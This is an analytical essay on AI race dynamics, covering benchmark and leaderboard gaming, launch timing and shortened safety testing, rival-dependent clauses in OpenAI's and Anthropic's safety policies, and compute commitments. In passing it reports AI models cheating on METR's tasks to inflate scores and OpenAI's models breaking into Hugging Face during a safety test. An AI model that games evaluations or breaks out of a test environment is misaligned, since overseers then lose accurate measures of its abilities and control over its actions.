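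Nobody seems to have published an AI-race experiment of this kind, though some older studies contain parts of it. Eriksson, Poulsen and Villeval (2009), in *Feedback and incentives*, varied both information and rewards. Participants received feedback on their relative performance continuously, once halfway through, or not at all, and were paid either for their own output or by tournament. In tournaments, people who were far behind almost never gave up, which is a reason not to assume that a laggard will quit when it learns the truth. Feedback also lowered the quality of weaker performers' work under both kinds of pay. But the feedback was always true, so the study could not show the effect of a false belief.

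In *Experimenting with the Arms Race*, Pilisuk (1984) let players ask to inspect a rival's weapons before making their move, and the rival could refuse. Because the players helped decide who knew what, it is hard to separate the effect of the information from the character of the people who sought or allowed it.

The closest match is an experiment on the nuclear arms race in which Plous (1987), in *Perceptual Illusions and Military Realities*, compared a prisoner's dilemma with what he called a perceptual dilemma. Plous (1993), in *The Nuclear Arms Race*, defines a perceptual dilemma as one where both sides like mutual disarmament best, but each thinks the other would most like to be the only one armed. It is an assurance game in which each side mistakes the other's preferences for those of a prisoner's dilemma.

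Some participants in the 1987 experiment faced a strategy that matched their moves, and others faced one that cooperated unconditionally at first and then matched. The cooperative opening produced significantly more cooperation in the perceptual dilemma than in the prisoner's dilemma. The belief explanation predicts this, since evidence of good intentions should help most when the rewards already favour restraint. Matching alone kept the competition going in both games, so someone had to cooperate first. In the AI race, a player who did so by choosing Safe while the rival chose Unsafe would have fallen half a step behind, which could decide the prize.

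## How benchmarks and leaderboards reward competition, and whether redesign would help

AI companies see each other's progress through public benchmark scores and leaderboards, whereas the players in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment could watch it on a shared screen. A high rank benefits a company only if other people act on it, so the strength of this incentive depends on how journalists, customers and investors use the scores.

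### From a score to money

The link from scores to publicity is the best documented. Developers once demonstrated their models' abilities mainly in peer-reviewed papers, but they now do so in press releases and blog posts that highlight results on benchmarks they choose. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that these posts largely define the state of the art for researchers and the public. Journalists also follow Arena, formerly Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. In February 2025, Bloomberg credited the site with announcing DeepSeek's arrival before the company became famous.

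Customers use scores too, though it is hard to say how much. Vals, founded in 2024, tests models on legal, financial and programming tasks. Clients consult its results when choosing a model, and its revenue has grown eightfold since 2025, according to the business magazine Inc. Russia. But customers do not all choose the top model. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) find that as the leading models drew closer together on Arena, use of models through OpenRouter, which offers access to many of them, spread across more developers. This suggests that first place is worth less than it would be in a winner-take-all contest.

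The evidence is weakest for the link to investment. Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) describes two benchmark results that affected funding. In 1987, AI systems failed to beat simple statistical methods on a US defence agency's speech recognition test, which helped cause a long funding drought. In 2012, a neural network's victory on ImageNet, an image classification test, helped end it. Both results affected the whole field, so they do not show how much more an investor will pay for the company in first place than for the one in second.

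Economists have begun to study this question, for example in *Benchmark Mineability and the Financing of AI Innovation* (Chan, 2026). *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites reports that investors treat Arena's rankings as a credible signal of quality. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market for AI tests in which capital flows towards high scores, but it lists this among the assumptions that the researchers stipulated rather than measured.

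### A contest that does not settle

Chen, Zhang and Hardt (2026), in *Leaderboard Incentives*, ask how developers would respond if a high rank benefited them and they could raise their scores by benchmark-specific tuning. This is training that improves a model's result on one test without a matching gain in general ability. For instance, a developer might train its model on thousands of practice questions in the test's format. Few benchmarks forbid this kind of training, which doesn't use the test's own answers.

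In their model, each developer has a model of fixed capability and chooses how much tuning effort, e, to add. Its payoff is

reward for its rank − c(e),

where c(e) is the cost of the tuning. The developers know each other's capabilities, but the benchmark's designer does not.

Suppose two models score 70 and 68 without tuning. First place is worth 5, second place is worth nothing, and each point of tuning costs 1. The developers must tune afresh for every release. The weaker model's developer can take first place for a little over 2, so it does. The stronger model's developer then tunes just enough to retake the lead. This continues until the winning score reaches 73, where the weaker model's developer would have to spend 5 to win 5, so it stops tuning. The stronger model's developer no longer needs its 3 points of tuning, so it stops too. The scores return to 70 and 68, and the weaker model's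 developer can again take first place for a little over 2.

Chen and colleagues prove that this happens whenever the extra reward some developer would get for overtaking the model just above it outweighs the tuning required. If the contest ever settled, the models would have to be ranked by strength, because a stronger model needs less tuning than a weaker one to reach any given score, and its advantage does not shrink at higher scores. The developer in last place would then gain nothing from tuning, so it would stop. The one above it would no longer need tuning to stay ahead, and so on up to the top. The contest could therefore settle only if nobody tuned, and that cannot last when the reward for overtaking outweighs the tuning required.

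The incentive to overtake depends more on the gap in reward between neighbouring ranks than on the total reward. A contest that rewards only first place is unstable at the top, and one that rewards the top ten equally is unstable around tenth place. If rewards fall gently from rank to rank, nobody gains much by moving up one. The paper says in passing that flat rewards cause the arms race, but its theorem shows the opposite. Overtaking also takes little effort when scores are close together, as they are on old tests where every leading model scores near the top and on new ones where every model scores near the bottom.

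The theorem covers only definite choices, and developers that randomise their choices can reach a stable pattern. In the example, standard contest theory has each developer leave its model untuned 40 per cent of the time and otherwise aim for a score picked at random between 70 and 73. Even this stable pattern is wasteful, since the two developers together spend 3 on average to win a prize of 5, and the weaker model still comes first 42 per cent of the time.

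### Tuning every model before the test

Chen and colleagues analyse a remedy called tune-before-test, in which the examiner gives every model the same training for the task before scoring it. This training gives every model the points that are easiest to gain from tuning, so further points cost more. Suppose the stronger model is still 2 points ahead afterwards, and each further point now costs 4. Overtaking it would cost a little over 8 and win only 5, so neither developer tunes. In this example, any cost above 2.5 per point is enough to deter tuning.

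For their case study, the researchers took five sizes of Qwen2.5, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba, and trained them on Winogrande, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. They treated size as a measure of capability. Without prior tuning, 18 extra training steps were enough to change the ranking, but after every model had been tuned for 3,000 steps, changing it would take at least 384,668 extra steps.

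The second figure comes from curves fitted to training runs of up to 3,000 steps, so it is more than a hundred times beyond anything the researchers observed. It shows that overtaking takes a great deal of training, but the exact number means little. The examiner may also need much less prior tuning. For the pair of models that was hardest to keep in order, the same curves suggest that about four steps would be enough if a higher place were worth 1,000 steps of effort.

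It is less clear how well the method would work on rival companies' models. Models in one family differ mainly in size and have had similar training, while models from different companies may respond quite differently to the same tuning. The examiner also has to train each model, so companies that keep their models' internals secret would have to permit this. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure costs money and may blur the difference between what a model can already do and how quickly it adapts. Developers might also build models that respond unusually well to the examiner's tuning.

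Keeping test questions secret is a simpler defence. Vals does not publish its tests, which stops developers from training on the answers. But it earns its money from the developers, who pay to have their models tested and use the results to find and fix weaknesses. They can still train on similar tasks, and every paid test gives them a better idea of which tasks to use.

### Luck, copies and private variants

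Arena has no fixed questions, so tune-before-test does not carry over easily. Its ranking has another weakness, which is that luck matters a great deal when models are close. Arena assumes that each model has a hidden quality R, and that people prefer model A to model B with probability

exp(R_A) / (exp(R_A) + exp(R_B)).

The leaderboard scores models by working out which quality levels would best explain people's votes. When Hays and colleagues wrote in early 2026, people preferred the first-ranked model to the twentieth only 58 per cent of the time, and each pair of models typically had tens to hundreds of votes. With so few votes and such small differences, chance could easily move a model several places.

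A company can exploit this by entering near-copies of its model. If two companies each enter one equally good model, each has a 50 per cent chance of coming first. If one company enters a second copy, its chance rises to two-thirds, and with a third copy to three-quarters. Hays and colleagues prove that copies help under the current system whenever a model has a reasonable but uncertain chance of winning, and they confirm this in simulations based on Arena's data. The effect would disappear with unlimited votes.

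Their remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each company to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the company's ranking, all the models concerned get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a company enters a model and a copy, and ranks the original first. If the copy gets lucky and scores 1,310 while the original scores 1,290, both get 1,290, so the company does no better than if it had entered only the original. A company may still gain from entering copies, but the most it can gain roughly halves each time the number of votes per pair quadruples.

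Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million votes on 243 models from 42 providers in *The Leaderboard Illusion* and found that Arena let a few companies test many versions privately and publish only the best result. Meta tested 27 private variants in one month before it released its Llama 4 models. If 27 versions were equally good and their scores differed only by luck, the best score would on average be about two standard errors too high. Real variants also differ in quality, so some of the gain from picking the best would reflect a real preference among Arena's voters.

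The same companies also received more data. Google and OpenAI each got about a fifth of all the votes and questions, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download and run) shared less than a third. This data helps with tuning. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a test of similar questions rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes with the companies they criticise and had entered its own models on the leaderboard. They disclose this, and say that Cohere's experience there prompted the study.

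*The Leaderboard Illusion* recommended that Arena publish every score, limit private variants (to three at a time, for instance), show models to voters at fair rates, retire open and closed models equally, and announce which models it retires. Arena has made smaller changes. In December 2024, after questions from the Cohere team, it published a policy promising to show models at consistent rates, but the researchers continued to see uneven ones. In April 2025, Arena said it was updating its rules because the version of Llama 4 that ranked near the top was not the one Meta had released to the public. When the paper appeared later that month, Arena's organisers defended private testing. According to Hays and colleagues, Arena in early 2026 published margins of error but still didn't allow ties, so two models got different places even when the votes didn't show which was better. Allowing ties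 would reduce the reward for gaining a fraction of a point by luck.

### Higher scores or faster development?

None of this yet shows that leaderboards cause an AI race. Tuning raises a score without making the model much more capable, and copies and private variants may not change the models at all. A company that spends a week on these tactics wastes that time, but it does not bring AGI closer and may not cut any safety tests. Chen and colleagues' model cannot show whether leaderboards cause a race, because it holds capability fixed and does not include safety effort.

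Raman and colleagues come closer, because the developers in their model invest in capability itself. Each developer divides its spending among areas such as mathematics and programming, weighing its average chance of beating the others against the cost. Because the reward rises smoothly with performance instead of jumping at each rank, the contest can reach a stable outcome if returns to investment diminish quickly enough. Developers with similar strengths tend to build similar models, while those with different strengths may specialise. In one example with two developers and two skills, each developer gets four times as much as the other from investing in its stronger skill, and each invests only in that skill.

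In the data from Arena and OpenRouter, developers improved most in the areas where they were behind, and the top of the leaderboard became more crowded, although companies kept some distinct strengths. We would expect this if competition directs investment. But companies would also catch up where they lag if they copied published methods or responded to customers' complaints, and it is usually easier to improve from a low level. Raman and colleagues do not claim that developers aim at any particular leaderboard, and they have no measure of how fast the field would have moved without leaderboards.

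Crowding at the top still matters for safety. In the model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes fewer precautions when its lead is smaller. A leaderboard where companies are only a few votes apart could therefore be a sign of danger, even if the leaderboard didn't cause the gap to narrow.

Redesign could make development faster. In the earlier example, the two models score 70 and 68. If a point of real improvement costs 2 and a point gained by tuning costs 1, the weaker model's developer tunes. Once tune-before-test raises the cost of tuning to 4 a point, the cheapest way to take first place is to build a better model, for a total of a little over 4. The ranking becomes more accurate, but the developers now compete on capability. Real improvements also last, so the contest no longer returns to where it began. If the aim is to slow a race, letting companies waste money on tuning may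 be better than giving them a test that only a more capable model can win.

Benchmarks may also affect safety by influencing which research gets done. In *Position*, Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues argue that when a field selects ideas by benchmark results, ideas that do not fit the benchmarks do not survive. They think the problem is becoming acute now that researchers want systems that are safe and interpretable as well as capable. The paper does not measure this effect, but it describes how leaderboards could reduce safety effort without anyone deciding to cut it.

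Evidence from inside companies would be more direct. OpenAI declared an internal "code red" after Google's Gemini 3 topped the rankings, which suggests that losing a lead can change a company's priorities. But Google was also gaining users at the time, so the rankings may not have been the cause.

Researchers could use the randomness in Arena's rankings to separate the effect of a model's rank from the effect of its quality. When two models are almost equally good, luck decides which comes first, so a researcher could compare companies that narrowly won first place with companies that narrowly missed it. Any later difference in sales or investment would measure the value of ranking first. If the runners-up then launched their next models sooner, or gave testers less time with them, the leaderboard would have caused them to rush. If they behaved just like the winners, the comparison would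 provide no evidence that the leaderboard causes haste.

### Scores as a source of false beliefs

Inflated scores can also mislead rivals. *Leaderboard Incentives* rules this out by assuming that developers know each other's true capabilities. That may be roughly true of large companies, which can test a competitor's model themselves once it is public. Investors, legislators and foreign governments are more likely to rely on published scores.

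Benchmark scores can misrepresent a model's ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a programming test it had helped create. Notes from the Circus' *The Automated Understudy* reports that OpenAI found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the problems it examined, and that every leading model it tested could reproduce some of the original solutions or problem texts from memory. OpenAI concluded that higher scores increasingly reflected how much of the test a model had seen in training. It recommended a replacement, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation in July because about 30 per cent of that test's tasks were also faulty. In the preceding eight months, the best score on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. Some of that rise was surely real progress, but outsiders could not tell how much.

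Models can also inflate their scores by cheating, without their developers' help. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, estimates the length of task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a human. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate was about 11 hours when METR counted attempts to cheat as failures, about 71 hours when it excluded them, and more than 270 hours when it counted them as successes. METR published all three figures and said that none was a robust measurement. A less careful tester might have published only the highest, and a rival government that believed it would have thought the model could handle tasks more than 20 times as long as the lowest estimate.

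A benchmark error worsens a race if it makes a leader think its rivals are close, because the leader then gives up safety to protect its lead. An inflated score can also keep a laggard in the race if its investors come to believe it has nearly caught up. Better benchmarks would correct both errors. But where inflated scores had hidden the fact that two rivals were level, correcting the scores might make both hurry.

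A better benchmark gives everyone more information about their rivals, but it also changes what a company has to do to reach first place. Introducing one is therefore not a clean test of whether beliefs or incentives drive a race.

### Ranking companies on safety

If rank motivates companies, ranking them on safety might encourage them to be safer. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, has graded leading AI companies in its AI Safety Index since December 2024. No company got more than a C+ in the first three editions, up to December 2025.

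There is little sign that the grades have changed what companies do. OpenAI rose from a D+ to a C+ over those three editions, but the institute also revised its criteria, and new laws in Europe and California were pushing companies to publish more about their safety practices. Companies that improved their grades may also have been responding to the press or their own staff. Measuring the effect of the grades would require comparing companies that the index covers with similar ones that it leaves out, and there are very few companies to compare.

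In principle, a modest reward for caution could matter. In the two-player game of caution and racing, a developer whose payoff is 3.5 for racing against a cautious rival should be cautious only if it is more than 80 per cent sure that its rival will be. If caution also earned it a good safety grade worth 0.5, 60 per cent would be enough. But the grade has value only if it brings in customers, recruits or lighter regulation. A customer choosing a programming assistant benefits directly from a more capable one, while the benefit of avoiding a catastrophe is spread over everyone.

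Companies can also tune for safety grades. Publishing a policy is easier than delaying a launch to follow it, so a company might raise its grade without becoming any safer. Graders can make this harder by checking what companies do rather than what they publish. They can also award grades that every careful company can earn, instead of rankings in which one company can rise only if another falls.

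A safety ranking could give the top-ranked developer a reason to deploy sooner. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its system is safer than its rival's sees deploying first as a way to protect the world. A company at the top of a safety index could cite its grade as proof that its system is safer, even if that grade were only a C+.

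## How rivals' launches shape release dates and safety testing

A company that launches a model before its rival may win customers, contracts and publicity that would otherwise have gone to the rival. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, give several reasons this lead might last. Users' questions and corrections help a company improve its model, which attracts more users. Businesses that have built a model into their work, and people whose assistant has learned their habits, find it hard to switch. A company can also use its best model to help build the next one, but it can do that without releasing the model, so this is a reason to hurry development rather than the launch.

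AI developers' technical leads are now short. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many benchmark scores into a capability index. According to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*, first place on this index changed hands 17 times between February 2024, when Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus overtook OpenAI's GPT-4, and June 2026. The median lead lasted about seven weeks. GPT-4 had led for about a year, and the next longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted just over three months.

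Suppose a company has a model that would lead for seven weeks if it launched today, but its testers want four more weeks. If the rival's launch date stays the same, the company would lose more than half its time in first place by waiting. If the model would lead for a year, the same wait would take up only 8 per cent of that time. The company loses four weeks in first place in both cases, so faster turnover makes waiting hurt more mainly if the benefits come at the launch itself, from headlines and from customers who are choosing a supplier that month. A delay of eight weeks could then mean launching in second place and missing those benefits.

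Fast turnover at the top is also a reason for patience, because a company that misses first place can expect the new leader to lose it soon. A company that thinks one missed launch will leave it permanently behind is probably wrong about the technology, but it may be right about the market. Epoch's index does not measure how many customers stay with a model after a better one appears.

### Launching first or letting a rival try

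In the model by Choi and colleagues, two companies each have a new AI system that may be unsafe. Each can launch now, or test for a period and then decide whether to launch. A launch reveals whether the system is safe. If it is unsafe, the company pays for part of the harm and withdraws the system. If only one company launches early and its system is safe, it keeps more than half the market when the other enters.

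To illustrate their formulas with invented figures, suppose a safe system earns $100 million a period for a company that has the market to itself, an unsafe one costs that company $450 million, and each system has a 20 per cent chance of being unsafe. Assume for now that a period of testing reveals every fault. A company that launches early and alone can expect to lose $10 million in the first period (0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 450). If both launch early, they split the market and the liability, so each can expect to lose $5 million. Each would be better off if both waited.

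But an early launch brings a larger share of the market later. If the early company keeps 65 per cent instead of 50, it gains $15 million in the second period, as long as both systems are safe. If the rival's system is unsafe, testing keeps it off the market and the head start makes no difference. When the two systems' risks are independent, both are safe 64 per cent of the time and the head start is worth $9.6 million on average. When the systems are so alike that either both are safe or neither is, both are safe 80 per cent of the time and the head start is worth $12 million on average.

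Similar technology can therefore make it profitable to launch first. With identical risks, the $12 million gain exceeds the $10 million loss, so launching early pays even if the rival waits, and the companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. With unrelated risks, the gain is only $9.6 million, so a company should wait if its rival does. But if the rival launches early, the loss from joining it is only $5 million, so the company should launch too. This is an assurance game, in which Choi and his co-authors attribute a premature launch to the fear of missing out.

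The table shows how sure a company must be that its rival will wait before waiting is its own better choice.

| Market share the early company keeps | Unrelated risks | Identical risks |
|---|---|---|
| 55% | Waiting is always better | Waiting is always better |
| 60% | 28% | 60% |
| 65% | 92% | Launching is always better |
| 70% | Launching is always better | Launching is always better |

Beliefs about the rival's plans matter only in the two middle rows, but beliefs about the size of the head start matter in every row, and they could easily be wrong. Choi and his co-authors cite work by Hagiu and Wright suggesting that user data may bring little advantage when competitors can get similar data or when models soon stop improving from it. If a company expects to keep 70 per cent of the market but would really keep 55 per cent, misperception makes it launch too early, even when it knows exactly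 what its rival will do.

The chance to learn from a rival's launch, by contrast, gives companies a reason to wait. Safety tests miss some faults, and if two systems are alike, one company's launch can reveal faults in the other's system. Suppose the two systems share the same risks, each has a 25 per cent chance of being unsafe, testing catches 80 per cent of unsafe systems, and a company that launches early would keep 60 per cent of the market. Compared with both companies waiting, launching alone would cost a company about $10 million and earn its rival about $13 million, because the rival would find out for certain whether its own system was safe. The two companies together would gain about $3 million, but neither wants to take the loss from launching alone, so both wait.

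The head start from launching first matters more when it is large and when tests reveal nearly as much as a launch would, while learning from a rival's launch matters more when tests are poor and the systems are alike. As the chance of a fault rises, the companies go from launching too early, to launching later than would maximize their joint profit, to waiting when that is the right choice. Similarity between the systems strengthens both effects, because it makes the head start more valuable and a rival's trial more informative, but the paper finds that overall it makes premature launches more likely.

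"Too early" and "too late" are judged here by the companies' combined profit. The public may prefer a longer wait, because it bears the harm that liability does not cover. The model also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe system, which is impossible once the company has let people download it. Nobody can benefit from a rival's trial if it ends in a global catastrophe.

### Four cases

The best-documented response to a rival's launch is OpenAI's "code red". In early December 2025, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Patria.cz, Sam Altman told staff to concentrate on making ChatGPT faster, more personal and able to answer a wider range of questions. To free up people, OpenAI postponed work on advertising, on AI agents for health and shopping, and on a personal assistant called Pulse.

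Altman seems to have read Google's advance correctly. Gemini 3, released in November, had beaten OpenAI's models on industry benchmarks and sent the share price of Google's parent company up sharply. Gemini had already grown from 450 million monthly users in July to 650 million in October. Altman also told staff that an OpenAI model due the following week was ahead of Google's. If he was right, OpenAI was more worried about its product than about a lasting gap in capability.

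The code red changed OpenAI's priorities by postponing commercial projects, so it isn't evidence that the company reduced its safety effort. The new model launched only a week later, so most of the work on it must have been done before Gemini 3 came out. To show that Google's launch reduced OpenAI's testing, we would need to know the release date and test schedule OpenAI had planned beforehand.

Launches on the same day are weaker evidence. OpenAI announced GPT-4 and Anthropic announced Claude on 14 March 2023, but the shared date does not show whether either company knew the other's plans. If two companies each make 12 announcements a year on random working days, there is about a 45 per cent chance that they will share at least one date. With four such companies, a shared date is almost certain. A preference for the same days of the week would make shared dates even more likely.

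Deliberately timing a launch to clash with a rival's does not necessarily reduce safety. A company whose model is finished and already fully tested might announce it a day earlier than planned to take attention away from the rival.

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, citing people familiar with OpenAI's tests, reported that staff and outside groups had only days to test its newest models, compared with several months previously. This fits Brundage's account of shrinking test periods across the industry. OpenAI faced real competition, since DeepSeek had released R1 in January and other companies were launching comparable models. But the shorter testing time was not clearly a response to any one launch, so it is hard to say whether OpenAI misread a rival.

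OpenAI gave another reason for changing how it tests. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), published four days after the newspaper's report, it wrote that advances in reasoning let it improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built more automated tests to keep up. Under the framework, every relevant model goes through these tests, while slower work, such as expert attacks on the model or laboratory studies, happens when an internal safety group asks for it. Faster testing may be sensible for a small update, but the same system could also let a company launch a much more capable model after only the quick tests if the safety group asks for nothing more.

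In July 2026, some outside testers were still complaining that they got days instead of weeks to test a model before its release, according to the Axios article *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*. Several testers often had to share one connection to a model, with usage limits, so they could not run large tests in time. Axios linked these problems to the race to market but did not name a launch that had made a company shorten a particular test.

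Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, gave Axios a different explanation. He thought test periods were short and access was limited because companies grant access voluntarily, which leaves testers dependent on their goodwill. Rising costs made the problem worse. A company without close rivals might also give testers little time if nothing obliged it to do more, so we cannot tell from the complaints how much rivalry contributed.

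Focusing on launch dates may also miss dangers that arise earlier. The week before the Axios article, OpenAI's models had broken into the AI company Hugging Face during a safety test. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the testing organisation Apollo Research, argued that a misaligned model (one whose goals differ from its developer's) could do harm during training or internal tests. A company that postpones a launch for more testing could therefore have already taken the larger risk months earlier.

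A fairer test of rivals' influence would compare launches by the same company. If its testers consistently got less time in the weeks after a competitor's release than at other times, for models of similar capability, that would be evidence of haste. Dated internal plans would be better evidence, because they could show whether the company shortened its tests after learning of the release. They might also show what it believed about the rival's next launch.

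### OpenAI's rule about careless rivals

Under some companies' safety rules, a belief about a rival can now change how much caution the company requires of itself. OpenAI's April 2025 *Preparedness Framework* requires adequate safeguards before the release of any model with "High" capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or AI self-improvement. A model with "Critical" capability also needs them during development.

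The framework allows an exception. If OpenAI can "rigorously confirm" that another developer has built or released such a model without comparable safeguards, it "could adjust accordingly the level of safeguards that we require". Three conditions apply:

- OpenAI must judge that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
- It must publicly acknowledge the change.
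- It must keep its safeguards "at a level more protective than the other AI developer" and share information to support that claim.

The announcement mentioned only a rival that releases a high-risk system, but the framework also covers a rival that develops one without releasing it. Outsiders know much less about unreleased systems, so they are more likely to hold false beliefs about them. Fortune (2025) reported that the exception drew immediate criticism.

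A reasonable argument for the exception is that strict safeguards on OpenAI's model will stop fewer attacks if criminals can already get the same dangerous capability from a rival's unguarded model. But a mistake about the rival could make everyone less careful. Suppose safeguards could be scored out of 100, with OpenAI at 90 and its rival at 85. OpenAI wrongly concludes that the rival is at 50 and drops to 60. If the rival has the same rule, it can now correctly conclude that OpenAI's safeguards are weaker than its own, and drop to 65. As with false claims about rival states, OpenAI's mistake would have helped bring the rival's safeguards closer to what OpenAI wrongly believed they were.

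OpenAI itself judges whether the conditions hold. Its Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, makes a recommendation, and the company's leadership decides. Outsiders could challenge the decision once OpenAI publicly acknowledged it, but the framework does not require an outside body to confirm OpenAI's view of the rival beforehand.

Rivals also affect the group's ordinary decisions. When it judges whether a model's safeguards are sufficient, it considers the risk that other companies' models already create, using public evidence about those models' safeguards. The framework applies the three conditions to lowering the required level of safeguards, but not to this judgement. A belief about a rival could therefore influence a decision without OpenAI announcing that it had adjusted its rules.

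OpenAI has also published a separate governance framework to explain how it complies with new rules in California and the European Union. A regulator could examine whether OpenAI had followed its own procedure, but would need information from a rival to check OpenAI's belief about that rival's safeguards.

The April 2025 wording may soon change. In August, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was revising the framework and that its new monitoring added about 20 per cent to computing costs. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still linked to the 2025 version. The changes announced so far have made precautions stricter, and OpenAI has since held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra.

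### Anthropic's rule about a significant lead

In February 2026, Anthropic adopted *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which made its rules depend on what rivals do. The previous policy committed Anthropic to keeping the risk from its own models acceptably low regardless of its competitors' actions. Anthropic now argues that if it paused while careless developers continued, those developers would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. It acknowledges that this situation has not yet arisen, so the change rests on a prediction about how rivals would behave.

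The change was less abrupt than it may seem. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone who pushed for the change, points out that earlier versions of the policy also allowed Anthropic to revise its main commitments if other developers did not make similar ones. The author acknowledges that Anthropic gave people the impression of a firmer promise.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, commits the company to delay in two situations. The first is when Anthropic has built or is about to build a "highly capable" model and has "clear evidence that no other competitor will soon develop such a model". It must then delay until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. The second is when Anthropic has "strong evidence" that every competitor that has such a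 model, or is about to have one, can make a strong argument of that kind. Anthropic must then match or exceed their precautions, and delay until it can.

A model counts as "highly capable" if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has probably helped to double the pace of AI progress. Neither commitment applies to a less capable model, even if Anthropic is far ahead.

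Neither commitment covers a close race against competitors that are careless or whose precautions Anthropic cannot assess. Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider pausing" in other situations too, and it clarified in April 2026 that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate. Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that it has used that freedom. But competitors get less assurance from Anthropic's freedom to pause than they would from a commitment to do so.

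The commitment to delay when ahead resembles the choice of the leader in Armstrong and colleagues' model, who can take more precautions when its lead is larger. It is also vulnerable to the same false belief. If Anthropic were a year ahead but thought a rival was two months behind, it would not consider itself bound to delay. An inflated benchmark score could be enough to create that impression. The wording makes such a mistake more likely to end a delay than to start one, because the commitment applies only when Anthropic has clear evidence that it is ahead and stops applying once Anthropic no longer believes it is.

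Uncertainty about competitors' safety has a similar effect. Suppose four competitors have highly capable models and are all careful, and Anthropic has an 80 per cent chance of getting strong evidence about each one. If these chances are independent, it will have evidence about all four only 41 per cent of the time. Otherwise, the commitment to match their precautions would not apply, even though all four were careful. Competitors can make the commitment more likely to apply by proving they are careful, which gives them a reason to be open about their safety work.

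Anthropic also has an incentive not to acknowledge a significant lead, because doing so can oblige it to delay under its new Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). Its wish to impress customers and investors gives it a reason to claim one. The old policy created a similar problem, according to one defence of the rewrite described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI. Declaring that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger burdensome precautions or a pause, so Anthropic had a reason not to declare it.

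Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer interprets the policy. Outside reviewers with no financial interest in the company assess its risk reports and can publicly disagree with the main claims. A separate review, roughly once a year, checks whether the company has followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements were right. The policy does not specifically give any of these people the job of verifying what Anthropic believes about its competitors. To do so, they would need to know what OpenAI and Google had not yet released, and Anthropic can only give them access to its own work.

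## How compute spending commits companies to speed, and what limits would do

Anthropic is free to pause, but it would still have to pay for most of its computers. Before it listed its shares in November 2026, it told investors that it had committed about $895.4 billion to purchases and leases, nearly all for compute, with $69.8 billion due within 12 months. Its third-quarter revenue was $16.96 billion, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

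### From an order to a deadline

Developers order compute before they know how much they will need. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports that Anthropic bought capacity 12 to 18 months ahead and that some of its contracts run into the mid-2030s. Tully (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers*, counted $630 billion of deals in the first version of the filing and found that Anthropic could not cancel about 70 per cent of them by value.

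Anthropic's customers have not made matching commitments. About 80 per cent of its revenue comes from businesses that pay for what they use, and many can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). Anthropic told investors that it must grow its customer base and "expand revenue rapidly" to meet its commitments.

Models less than six months old earned more than 80 per cent of Anthropic's revenue in the latest quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. This figure may exaggerate how much the company needs new models, since many customers who upgraded would have kept paying for the old version if nothing better had existed. But competitors keep releasing better and cheaper models. The same article cites estimates that freely downloadable models are about four months behind the best closed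 ones, and that the price of processing text with AI has fallen 97 per cent since the end of 2024. A company with fixed bills therefore needs new models largely because its rivals have them.

Tom's Hardware estimates that Anthropic's five largest compute deals would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year. At that quarter's growth rate of 47 per cent, annualised revenue would pass $103 billion in a little over three months. At 10 per cent a quarter, it would take about 13 months. The estimate spreads payments evenly, although the real ones start low and rise, and it leaves out salaries and other costs. Still, a delayed model could cause trouble by slowing growth, even if no customer left.

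### Where the money comes from

The four largest builders of data centres spent more than $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, 84 per cent more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for planned spending with figures for free cash flow (the cash left after running costs and investment) from a *Financial Times* report, which Finance.ua relayed in *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*.

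| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion |
| Alphabet (Google) | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion |

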